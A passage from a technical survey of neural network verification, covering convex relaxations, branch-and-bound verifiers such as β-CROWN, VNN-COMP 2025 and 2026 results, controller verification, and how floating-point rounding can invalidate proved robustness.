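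In the small network, the barrier is at 3. The point (1, 0) with a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 satisfies every triangle constraint, so no analysis of this kind can prove y ≤ 2.5.

The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table covers two handwritten-digit classifiers with the same architecture of two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network was trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool it, and the other was trained to make a relaxation-based proof succeed.

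| Share of test images | Trained on adversarial examples | Trained for provability |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 3.33% | 4.09% |
| Shown not robust by an attack | 15.86% | 13.39% |
| Not proved robust by the mixed-integer method | 34.37% | 14.45% |
| Not proved robust by the best separate relaxation | 61.59% | 17.24% |
| Not proved robust by a fast analysis | 71.34% | 18.32% |

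For the network trained on adversarial examples, the best possible relaxation improved on the fast analysis by only about ten percentage points. The mixed-integer method, with an hour per image, proved robustness for at least another 27% of the images, so much of the gap comes from imprecision in the relaxation. This imprecision matters far less for the network trained to be provably robust.

### Constraints that go beyond one ReLU

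One way past the barrier is to bound several ReLUs together. In the small network z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, so |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2. Because 2·ReLU(z) − z equals |z|, this means

2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2.

Rearranging gives y ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. The upper bound of 2 is exact and proves y ≤ 2.5. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues derive the same constraint in a worked example, and their method, k-ReLU, finds such constraints automatically for groups of k neurons. Analyzing a whole layer of n ReLUs jointly would require combining 2ⁿ cases, so they kept the groups to five or fewer.

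On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly proved robustness for 259 of 950 images, while a tool that uses joint constraints proved it for 506. DeepPoly took an average of 0.9 seconds per image and the other tool took 464 seconds. Some of the improvement may come from an exact encoding that the second tool used in one layer. In a cleaner comparison, on the first 100 images for another network, that tool proved 20 cases with separate triangles and 35 with joint constraints.

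*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes a different route. It still bounds one ReLU at a time, but in terms of all the inputs to that neuron instead of just their weighted sum z. This too is enough for the small network. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ lies between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding the two gives y ≤ 2. Both approaches recover information that the triangle discards, but working on a small example does not mean they are complete. *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that earlier work proved single-neuron relaxations incomplete, and describes the theoretical properties of multi-neuron relaxations as largely unexplored.

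### Training networks that are easy to analyse

An engineer who controls the training can also make the network easier to analyze. During training, the program computes a bound on the worst output over a small region around each example, then adjusts the weights to improve both that bound and ordinary accuracy. Salman and colleagues cite work in which carefully tuned training with interval bounds achieved state-of-the-art verified accuracy at the time, although these bounds are usually very loose on networks trained in other ways.

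Training networks for provability also helps exact methods. In the digit experiments, the mixed-integer solver settled every image for the networks trained this way, but reached its time limit on some images for the other networks. More elaborate relaxations add less for networks trained for provability. On a large digit classifier trained with abstract interpretation, DeepPoly proved 711 of 929 cases, and the joint constraints of Singh, Ganvir and colleagues raised this only to 736.

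Lemesle and colleagues also report results for classifiers of larger images, 224 by 224 pixels. These classifiers were trained in this way and were 95% accurate, and PyRAT proved that they were locally robust to small perturbations for more than 90% of the test set.

Training for provability can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the loss can be severe when the training asks for robustness to large changes. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the digit classifier trained this way misclassified 4% of unaltered images when the training allowed pixel changes of 0.1, and 39% when it allowed changes of 0.3. The relaxation was almost exact at 0.3, leaving robustness unproved for 60.17% of images when 59.85% actually lacked it, but the network was too inaccurate to be much use.

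## How are the two kinds of method combined?

Most current verifiers combine static analysis, which is fast, with exact search, which can settle what static analysis leaves undecided. There are five main ways to combine them.

### Static bounds inside an exact encoding

The mixed-integer encoding needs a lower and an upper bound on the input of every ReLU, and static analysis can supply them:

1. A static analysis computes bounds l and u on each ReLU's input z.
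2. The encoding replaces each ReLU that is always on with a = z and each that is always off with a = 0. For the unstable ones, l and u become the constants.
3. A mixed-integer solver searches the sign combinations that remain.

For the small network on the smaller region where x₁ is in [0.5, 1] and x₂ is in [−0.5, 0.5], interval analysis shows that z₁ and z₂ both lie in [0, 1.5]. Both ReLUs therefore pass their inputs through unchanged, and y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The maximum is 2, and the solver has no cases to split. On the full square, both ReLUs are unstable, and static analysis can supply only the constants −2 and 2.

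Tjeng and colleagues compute these bounds progressively, starting with interval arithmetic and running a linear program on a neuron only if its sign is still unknown. On one digit classifier, this cut the average time spent on bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image without increasing the number of cases the solver then had to explore.

Zonotopes are a middle option between intervals and linear programs. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes RefineZono, which first tries to prove the property with zonotopes alone. If that fails, it passes the zonotope bounds to the mixed-integer solver. On a small digit classifier, RefineZono took an average of 28 seconds per image, compared with 123 seconds with interval bounds and 35 seconds with bounds from linear programs. All three versions proved robustness for 85% of the images.

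The exact solver can also pass bounds to the static analysis. In a toy example from the same paper, the goal is to prove that a network's first output always exceeds its second. Zonotopes alone show only that the first is at least 1.65 and the second at most 3.6. RefineZono uses the exact solver to compute the best possible bounds for two neurons in the second layer, which raises one lower bound from 0.5 to 1 and the other from −1.5 to −1. The zonotope analysis continues from these tighter bounds. After a linear program at the last layer, the first output is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3, which proves the property.

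Exact bounds take longer to compute in deeper layers, because the solver has to encode every layer before the neuron in question. RefineZono therefore uses the exact solver in the early layers, linear programs in the next few, and plain zonotopes in the rest. Within a layer, it prioritizes neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights, and it sets a time limit for each one. A mixed-integer solver that stops early still returns a valid bound, but a less precise one. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) also limits exact encoding, using integer variables only for neurons chosen for refinement, because solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

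### Branch and bound with static bounds

A mixed-integer solver uses branch and bound, solving linear programs to bound each case. This design computes the bounds by static analysis instead, and each split fixes the sign of one unstable neuron's input. The splits make the method exact, although most of the computation is static analysis.

On the full square, the small network starts with the bound y ≤ 3, which doesn't settle y ≤ 2.5. The case z₁ ≤ 0 is finished at once, as it was for Reluplex, because y is at most 2 there. If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the upper line for the second ReLU gives

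y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

The bound is no better than before, so the tool splits this case on z₂, and y is at most 2 in both halves. Reluplex needed the same three cases, but here each one takes a few multiplications instead of a run of the simplex method.

A tool can also split the input region, which works well when there are few inputs. RefineZono divided the input region of a five-input collision-avoidance network into 6,300 boxes and proved a difficult property in 227 seconds. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, halving the range of every pixel once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so tools usually split ReLUs on image networks. More generally, covering the possible values with several sets can succeed where one set is too coarse. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) contains a two-input network whose robustness can be proved with two zonotopes but not with one.

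The procedure above has a gap if the tool computes its bounds with plain CROWN. Splitting a ReLU makes it linear in each case, but CROWN still bounds the result over the whole input region, including points that don't belong to the case. Suppose the small network had a third ReLU with input z₃ = x₁ − 0.5, and consider the case z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0, z₃ ≥ 0. No input satisfies all three conditions, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, so the first two require x₁ ≤ 0, while the third requires x₁ ≥ 0.5. CROWN cannot detect this and may leave such a case open even after the tool has split every ReLU.

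Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, close the gap by adding a multiple of each split condition to the bound. The signs are chosen so that the added terms are never negative inside the case:

y ≤ y − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ + β₃z₃, with every β ≥ 0.

If β₁ = β₂ = t/2 and β₃ = t, the added terms sum to −t/2. The upper bound on y then falls without limit as t grows, which is possible only if the case contains no inputs.

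In cases that contain inputs, β-CROWN uses gradient steps to search for the multipliers that give the tightest bound, as α-CROWN does for slopes. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. With the best slopes and multipliers, and fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, β-CROWN gives the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is sound and complete. Plain CROWN with ReLU splitting is sound but needs a linear-programming solver to find the empty cases.

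They tested the method on 100 robustness properties of a small colour-image classifier, with a limit of one hour each:

| How the tool bounds each case | Average time | Average number of splits | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN without the split conditions | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, same splitting rule as the linear programs | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
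| β-CROWN, better splitting rule | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN made about 500 times as many splits as the linear-programming tool in a tenth of the time. The figures for the two other tools come from their own developers, so differences in hardware account for some of the gap. The better splitting rule uses a quick estimate to shortlist ReLUs, then computes actual bounds for those before choosing which to split.

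Branch and bound can also serve as a static analysis whose bounds improve the longer it runs. If it stops early, the worst bound among the open cases is still valid for the whole region. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN proved robustness for 69.9% of images, against 51.0% for PRIMA, an analysis that relaxes several ReLUs jointly. The β-CROWN result also relied on an exact solver. Because the network was small, Wang and colleagues spent most of the time budget computing mixed-integer bounds for some of the hidden neurons before splitting began.

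### Cuts and clipping

A verifier can reduce the number of splits by tightening the relaxation in each case, for example by adding cutting planes. These are extra linear constraints that exclude some false behaviours and no true ones. The constraint 2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2 from the previous section is a cutting plane for the small network, and it proves y ≤ 2 without any split. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN, includes two procedures that add cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

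*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different source of imprecision. Existing tools usually compute the bounds l and u for each ReLU once, before splitting, and reuse them in every case. The lines around each ReLU in the hidden layers therefore stay loose even when a case covers only a small part of the input region. The tools reuse the bounds because updating them takes too long. In one example with about 6,000 hidden neurons, a full update took 10 seconds per case.

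Clip-and-Verify tightens these bounds with linear constraints that the analysis has already produced. For the small network, backward substitution gave y ≤ x₁ + 2. A counterexample needs y > 2.5, so it must have x₁ > 0.5, and the tool can discard the rest of the square. In what remains, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The upper line for each ReLU becomes 0.8z + 0.4, so

y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

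This proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting either ReLU.

Zhou and colleagues call this version relaxed clipping. It shrinks the box of inputs and then re-evaluates the stored linear formulas for the hidden neurons on the smaller box, which took 0.3 seconds in the example where a full update took 10 seconds. Their other version, complete clipping, keeps the constraint itself and finds the best bound for each neuron subject to it. The calculation is exact for one constraint and approximate for several. On a graphics processor, it ran about 880 times faster than Gurobi at similar accuracy, even with Gurobi limited to ten iterations. Clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96%, but typically by less.

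### Learning from conflicts

Ordinary branch and bound may rediscover the same contradiction in many cases. Logic solvers avoid this by recording the reason for each contradiction as a new constraint, called a clause. NeuralSAT's developers describe it as applying this idea to neural networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It combines conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique of modern logic solvers, with a static analysis that detects when a partial choice of signs cannot lead to a counterexample.

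The logic solver sees each ReLU as a true-or-false variable that records whether the ReLU is on or off. To look for an input with y > 2.5 in the small network, a solver of this kind could proceed as follows:

1. It sets the first ReLU to off. Static analysis gives y ≤ 2, a contradiction, so the solver records the clause "the first ReLU is on".
2. It then sets the second ReLU to on. Static analysis gives y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, so the solver records "the first ReLU is off or the second is off".
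3. The two clauses together force the second ReLU off. Static analysis gives y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, and no choices remain, so no counterexample exists.

With only two ReLUs in the network, the solver has no chance to reuse a clause, so it checks the same three cases as branch and bound. Suppose instead that the network has hundreds of ReLUs, including three with inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃. After finding that z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₃ ≥ 0 cannot all hold, the solver records this as a clause. Whenever it later sets the first two ReLUs to off, it can immediately set the third to off, whatever it has chosen for the other ReLUs.

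A clause helps most when it mentions few ReLUs. If the search has made forty choices and the analysis cannot identify a smaller set that causes the conflict, the clause excludes only that combination of forty and is unlikely to be useful again. Clause learning also makes an error in the static analysis more damaging, because a wrong clause can remove cases throughout the search, while a wrong bound in branch and bound removes only one case.

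### Proving a simpler network first

Abstraction refinement starts with a simplified model and makes it more detailed only when necessary. Urban and Miné describe its use on conventional software, including Microsoft's checks of Windows device drivers. For a neural network the steps are:

1. Build a simpler network that allows every behaviour of the original relevant to the property, and possibly more.
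2. Check it with an exact solver. If the property holds for the simpler network, it holds for the original.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, run the original network on that input. If the original also violates the property, the counterexample is genuine.
4. Otherwise it is a false alarm. Restore some of the lost detail and try again.

Pulina and Tacchella applied this idea to networks with sigmoid activations in 2010. They replaced each curve with a coarse enclosure and made it finer after false alarms. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz later developed a version that merges neurons in ReLU networks.

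One way to merge the two ReLU neurons in the small network is to first shift the inputs so that they are never negative, with u₁ = x₁ + 1 and u₂ = x₂ + 1. The ReLU inputs become u₁ + u₂ − 2 and u₁ − u₂. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of weights and the larger constant, so its input is u₁ + u₂. This is at least as large as either original input, so 2·ReLU(u₁ + u₂) is at least as large as y everywhere.

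The merged network has one ReLU and a maximum output of 8, which is enough to prove y ≤ 10. For y ≤ 2.5, the solver might return (1, 1) as a counterexample, because the merged network outputs 8 there. The original network outputs 2 at that point, so this is a false alarm. Separating the two neurons again restores the original network, so merging them saved no work. The method saves work on a larger network if the property can be proved while many neurons are still merged.

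Urban and Miné note that the refinement may never end for conventional programs. With merged ReLUs it must end, because after finitely many steps the tool restores the original network and the exact solver can decide the question. Refinement isn't guaranteed to end with enclosures of a sigmoid curve, because they can always become finer without becoming exact.

### Running the methods in stages

A simpler combination runs separate methods in order of cost and stops at the first definite answer. The description of NNV in the report by Kaulen and colleagues gives this order:

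1. Run the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and look for a counterexample.
2. If there is none, try a coarse static analysis.
3. If that leaves the property undecided, try a tighter one.
4. Where possible, finish with an exact analysis, and continue until the property is settled or time runs out.

For harder benchmarks NNV may skip some of these stages or start at a different one.

Coarse analysis can prove a property but cannot refute one, so it complements sampling, which can only refute. If the specification for the small network were y ≤ 1.5, about one random point in seven would violate it, so a handful of samples would probably be enough to refute it.

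NNV's later stages use star sets, which add linear constraints to the symbols of a zonotope, much as PyRAT's constrained zonotopes do. The approximate analysis encloses each unstable ReLU in a relaxation, while the exact analysis splits the set in two at each one. For the small network, the exact analysis would end with the four triangles. If the property is false, it can return the complete set of inputs that violate it, which gives an engineer much more information than a single counterexample.

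The tool nnenum also uses star sets. It moves between several levels of abstraction, and the levels that need less computation use zonotopes and linear bounds. Its developers say that it remains complete for ReLU networks.

Other verifiers mix several of these designs. α,β-CROWN mainly uses branch and bound, but on smaller networks it can pass bounds from α-CROWN to a mixed-integer solver. PyRAT splits the inputs on smaller problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once and repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that could still be unsafe.

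### When a combination stays sound and complete

A combination is sound if every method that can mark a case as proved is sound and the cases together cover all of X. The order of the methods and the rule for choosing splits affect only the running time, not soundness. A poor choice of split may make a proof take days.

One unsound component is enough to lose the guarantee. NNV has an optional method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, so answers from that method are not proofs in the sense used here. Rounding errors can also invalidate the guarantee. Lemesle and colleagues explain that PyRAT's protection against them works only on ordinary processors, and that users can switch it off for speed.

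If an exact solver reuses the bounds from a static analysis, one bound that is too narrow can make both results wrong, so the solver is not an independent check on the analysis.

Completeness also requires that the splitting end after finitely many steps and that the method applied to the final cases decide them exactly. β-CROWN with ReLU splitting meets both conditions, but plain CROWN with ReLU splitting fails the second.

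A tool that splits only the input ranges may never finish proving a true property. The small network satisfies y ≤ 2, and splitting the ReLUs proves it with the three cases above. If a tool halves the input ranges instead, one box always contains the corner (1, 1), where z₂ = 0. In a box of side d at that corner, the linear bound is 2 + d/2, which is above 2 however small the box becomes, so the tool would keep splitting forever. It can prove y ≤ 2.5, because the bound falls below 2.5 once d is less than 1. Input splitting therefore works when the property holds with some margin.

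Even a complete verifier resolves only some of the questions under a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues point out that it still has an advantage, because a longer limit can let it resolve more of them, while a single static analysis pass gives the same answer regardless of the limit.

### When combining does not help

All five designs work best when static analysis alone can show that most ReLUs are stable, meaning always active or always inactive across the inputs being checked. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. In the classifier trained for provability, an average of 121 ReLUs were unstable around each image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. In the one trained on adversarial examples, 546 were unstable and verification took 136 seconds.

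The number of unstable neurons matters more than the size of the network. Another of their classifiers had only 500 ReLUs, but about 60% of them were unstable, and verification took an average of 312 seconds. A different verifier, based on the relaxation used to train this network, proved robustness for 372 images on which the mixed-integer method reached its 20-minute limit. The mixed-integer method is complete in principle, but the relaxation was more useful for those images.

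When most neurons are unstable, static bounds remove few 0-or-1 variables, and the constraints on the remaining variables have loose constants. Each split fixes the state of one ReLU and leaves hundreds of other sources of error. Clauses tend to involve many ReLUs. A simplified network produces false alarms until the tool has restored most of the original network.

Extra refinement can also take much longer without proving robustness for more images. On one colour-image classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, Singh and colleagues found that DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 46% of images in an average of 0.6 seconds. RefineZono also proved 46%, but took 765 seconds. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, RefineZono proved 38% compared with DeepPoly's 30%, but took almost 14 minutes per image instead of about a second.

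An engineer who meets this problem can shrink the input region, as in the small example where both ReLUs became stable, but the proof then covers fewer inputs. The engineer can also change the network. Tjeng and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training objective that rewards stable ReLUs, and they found that networks with many zero weights were easier to verify.

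## How much can combined tools prove?

The best verifiers now settle nearly every benchmark question about networks with only a few inputs. They leave many questions about image classifiers undecided, and they have trouble with some very small networks when the question covers a long series of control steps. Most of the evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers.

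### The 2025 competition

Each competition question, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The 2025 organisers grouped the instances into 25 benchmarks, 16 in a regular track and 9 in an extended track. They ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each team could choose one with a graphics processor or one with more ordinary processors. Each benchmark's proposer chose its time limits, which could total at most six hours.

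A correct answer earned 10 points, whether it was a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer cost 150 points, an undecided result cost nothing, and speed earned nothing. The organisers then rescaled each benchmark so that the best tool on it scored 100, which made 1,600 the highest possible total in the regular track. Kaulen and colleagues give these results for the track's 2,699 instances:

| Tool | Score | Answers counted as correct | Of these, reported proofs |
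|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 |

NNV ranked above nnenum despite giving almost 500 fewer answers, because every benchmark had equal weight and NNV entered 15, while nnenum entered 11. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound", so SobolBox isn't a verifier in the sense used here.

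### Small, large and hard

Four benchmarks show how much the results vary. The counts are for α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Networks | Input region | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 45 networks, 300 ReLUs each, 5 inputs | Ranges of aircraft states | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2 networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 3,072 inputs | Neighbourhood of one image | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
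| VGGNet16, image classification | 1 network, 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | At most 20 min on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| ViT, image classification | 2 networks, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, 3,072 inputs | Every pixel may change by up to 1/255 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The ACAS Xu result is real progress. When researchers first posed these questions, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 in under two minutes each.

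The other rows also show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The ViT networks are vision transformers, which have more kinds of nonlinearity than plain ReLU networks. They have about 1/1,800 as many parameters as VGGNet16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the ViT instances undecided. Some VGGNet16 instances allow only one pixel to change, which makes even a huge network manageable.

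The choice of instances matters just as much. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images for which plain CROWN can already prove robustness. The ViT benchmark leaves out similar easy cases and images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample. The share of instances settled is therefore a success rate on instances selected for being hard, and is a poor estimate of the share of all images a tool could handle.

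All 124 regular-track instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided involve image classifiers: 71 in CIFAR-100, 27 in a benchmark from the CORA team, 25 in TinyImageNet and one in MetaRoom.

### The 2026 edition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current standings, from July 2026. It covers 13 tools, with 3,373 instances in 24 regular benchmarks and 245 in six extended ones. All 16 regular benchmarks from 2025 returned, a few in updated form. Seven more, including VGGNet16 and ViT, moved up from the extended track, and one was new.

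α,β-CROWN came first again. Vibecheck, a newcomer, was second, followed by PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so if the listing is right, its fall from second to fourth reflects new competition and a different mix of benchmarks, not a change in the tool.

Vibecheck combines many of the methods described above. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes years to write. But a competition ranking can't establish whether anyone should rely on Vibecheck's proofs.

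SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, placed ninth. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without splitting the problem into cases. It finished ahead of four other tools, including nnenum, though it attempted every benchmark and nnenum attempted only twelve. Its developer intends it partly as a way to spot benchmarks that have become too easy to separate good verifiers from ordinary ones.

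### What a second tool adds

A portfolio runs several tools on the same question and takes the first definite answer. It helps if the tools are complementary, meaning that each settles questions the others leave undecided.

In the 2025 totals, α,β-CROWN answered 95.4% of the regular instances, so all the other tools together could add at most the remaining 4.6%. On 12 of the 16 benchmarks, they could add nothing. There was one definite gain on MetaRoom, where α,β-CROWN answered 99 of 100 instances and PyRAT answered all 100.

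NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, apparently a much larger gain, but α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs conflict with a counterexample. When the organisers allowed counterexamples a small tolerance for rounding, they counted exactly 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. NNV's probabilistic method for large networks probably produced these answers. Including them in a portfolio would increase the number of answers but make its results unsound.

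The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, also settles many instances that no other tool does. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks that its proposers rewrote to make stable neurons unstable without changing the function. α,β-CROWN answered 171 of its 220 instances. The four other tools that scored gave 111 answers in total, so α,β-CROWN alone settled at least 60 instances. It was also the only tool to score on LSNC-ReLU, with 80 answers, and on traffic-sign recognition, with 43. Those two results mostly reflect participation, since five of the other six teams listed neither benchmark among their entries.

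A second tool may be more useful for checking the first tool's answers than for adding new ones. On the 100 MetaRoom instances, PyRAT reported 97 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported five counterexamples, so their results must conflict on at least two instances. An engineer who ran only one of the tools would not have seen the conflict.

Agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it looks. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on the same approach, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Some also share code. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, so a bug there could produce the same wrong proof in both.

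### Networks that steer a moving system

VNN-COMP mostly tests properties of a single pass through a network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each command changes the next input. To prove that such a system stays safe, a tool starts with a set of possible states and encloses every command the network could give. It then encloses every motion that could follow before the next command. The result becomes the starting set for the next step, so any excess in one enclosure carries over into later ones.

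A one-variable example shows how bad this can get. Let the state x start anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the controller add the command −x/2 to it at each step. Every step halves the state, so after ten steps it lies within about 0.001 of zero. Suppose an analysis stores the state and the command as two separate intervals. This loses the fact that they always have opposite signs, so the computed interval for the state grows by half at each step instead of shrinking by half. After ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58, and a controller that works perfectly appears unstable.

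Practical tools avoid the crudest form of this error by carrying the relation between state and command from step to step. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four such tools did on 12 benchmarks. The organisers call it a friendly competition and do not rank the tools. These are some of the results for the three that model the controller as giving commands at fixed intervals:

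| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches a set height and stays there | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Undecided |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 14 min |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |

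The tools complement each other much more clearly here than in VNN-COMP. CORA is about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it can't settle the double pendulum. Splitting the initial states helps but takes more computation, and CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's into 1,024 pieces. Training also makes a large difference. The two robot controllers have the same architecture, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the one with ordinary training.

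Two of the 12 benchmarks remain unsolved in their full form. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole, and its network issues a command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 commands. CORA proved the property only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the starting states. The other is a spacecraft docking task with a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys this limit for half the original range of starting velocities. Simulations suggest that the controller works, but no tool could prove this for all the required starting states.

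These networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the tools settled essentially the same instances. The main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster.

The proofs also depend on how the physical system and its timing are modeled. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously, and found that the single-pendulum controller violates its specification. The other three tools model a new command every 0.05 seconds, as intended in the benchmark, and proved that the same controller satisfies the specification.

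### What the scores measure

A benchmark enters the regular track of VNN-COMP if at least half of the participants vote for it, and many benchmarks come from the teams that make the tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025. Its tool also did very well on benchmarks from other groups, so those seven don't explain its lead. But nobody chose the 25 to represent what aircraft or medical device makers need to prove.

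Most of the image properties concern local robustness, often over tiny regions. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when an indoor robot's camera moves slightly, with limits such as 0.01 millimetres of movement or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A score of 99 out of 100 on MetaRoom is therefore very little evidence about how a classifier behaves when the camera shakes. Some benchmarks come closer to a safety requirement. Cersyve tests whether a network that marks out safe states does so correctly over the whole bounded range of states. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 Cersyve instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but the networks have only two to six inputs. The 2026 edition also introduced a specification format that can relate several runs of a network to one another.

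Overall success rates depend on the mix of instances. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 40% of the regular instances from 2025, and its networks have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Without it, α,β-CROWN's success rate falls from 95.4% to 92.3%. But the time limits make the rates lower than an applicant could achieve by letting a verifier run for days on a property that matters.

The scoring also catches false proofs only when a counterexample exposes them, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. On safeNLP, SobolBox reported that 795 of the 1,080 properties held, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647, so at most 433 could be true. Yet SobolBox received only 21 penalties under the scoring used for the main ranking.

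SoundnessBench tests for this problem with instances that all have a hidden counterexample, so every reported proof is false. In 2025, NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs on it and CORA reported 18, and the main ranking gave both tools points for them. Under the alternative scoring, which tolerated small rounding differences in counterexamples, their wrong-answer counts rose by 12 and 18.

Even when the penalty works as intended, fifteen correct answers cancel one false proof, so a tool can occasionally be wrong and still rank near the top. An applicant who relies on one proof about one network has no other answers to offset an error in it.

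## Does a proof hold for the installed software?

An aircraft or an insulin pump runs a compiled program that uses rounded numbers to approximate the mathematical function a verifier analyses. A proof about the trained network therefore covers the installed software only if rounding cannot break the proven property, the verifier's result is correct, and the compiled program implements the same network. Developers of conventional flight software address similar problems by combining several formal tools.

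### Rounding can break a proved property

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic with real numbers. A device typically uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only 24 significant binary digits, and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, in 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but it gives 1 if the processor subtracts first.

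Suppose the last layer of the small network also adds 33,554,436 to y and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so y ≤ 2.5 is still true and a verifier can prove it. At the input (1, 0), the exact output is 2. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 4 apart. The exact sum, 33,554,438, is halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it up to 33,554,440. After the subtraction, the device outputs 4.

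That constant is contrived, but rounding can also defeat proofs about ordinary trained networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on a digit classifier and a colour-image classifier. They took 32 images for each that MIPVerify had proved robust, and attacked five different ways of computing the networks' convolutional layers in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The attack had three steps:

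1. Dim the image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust, so that dimming it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the altered image, within the allowed change, that comes closest to being misclassified.
3. Make random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels of that image until rounding errors tip it into another class.

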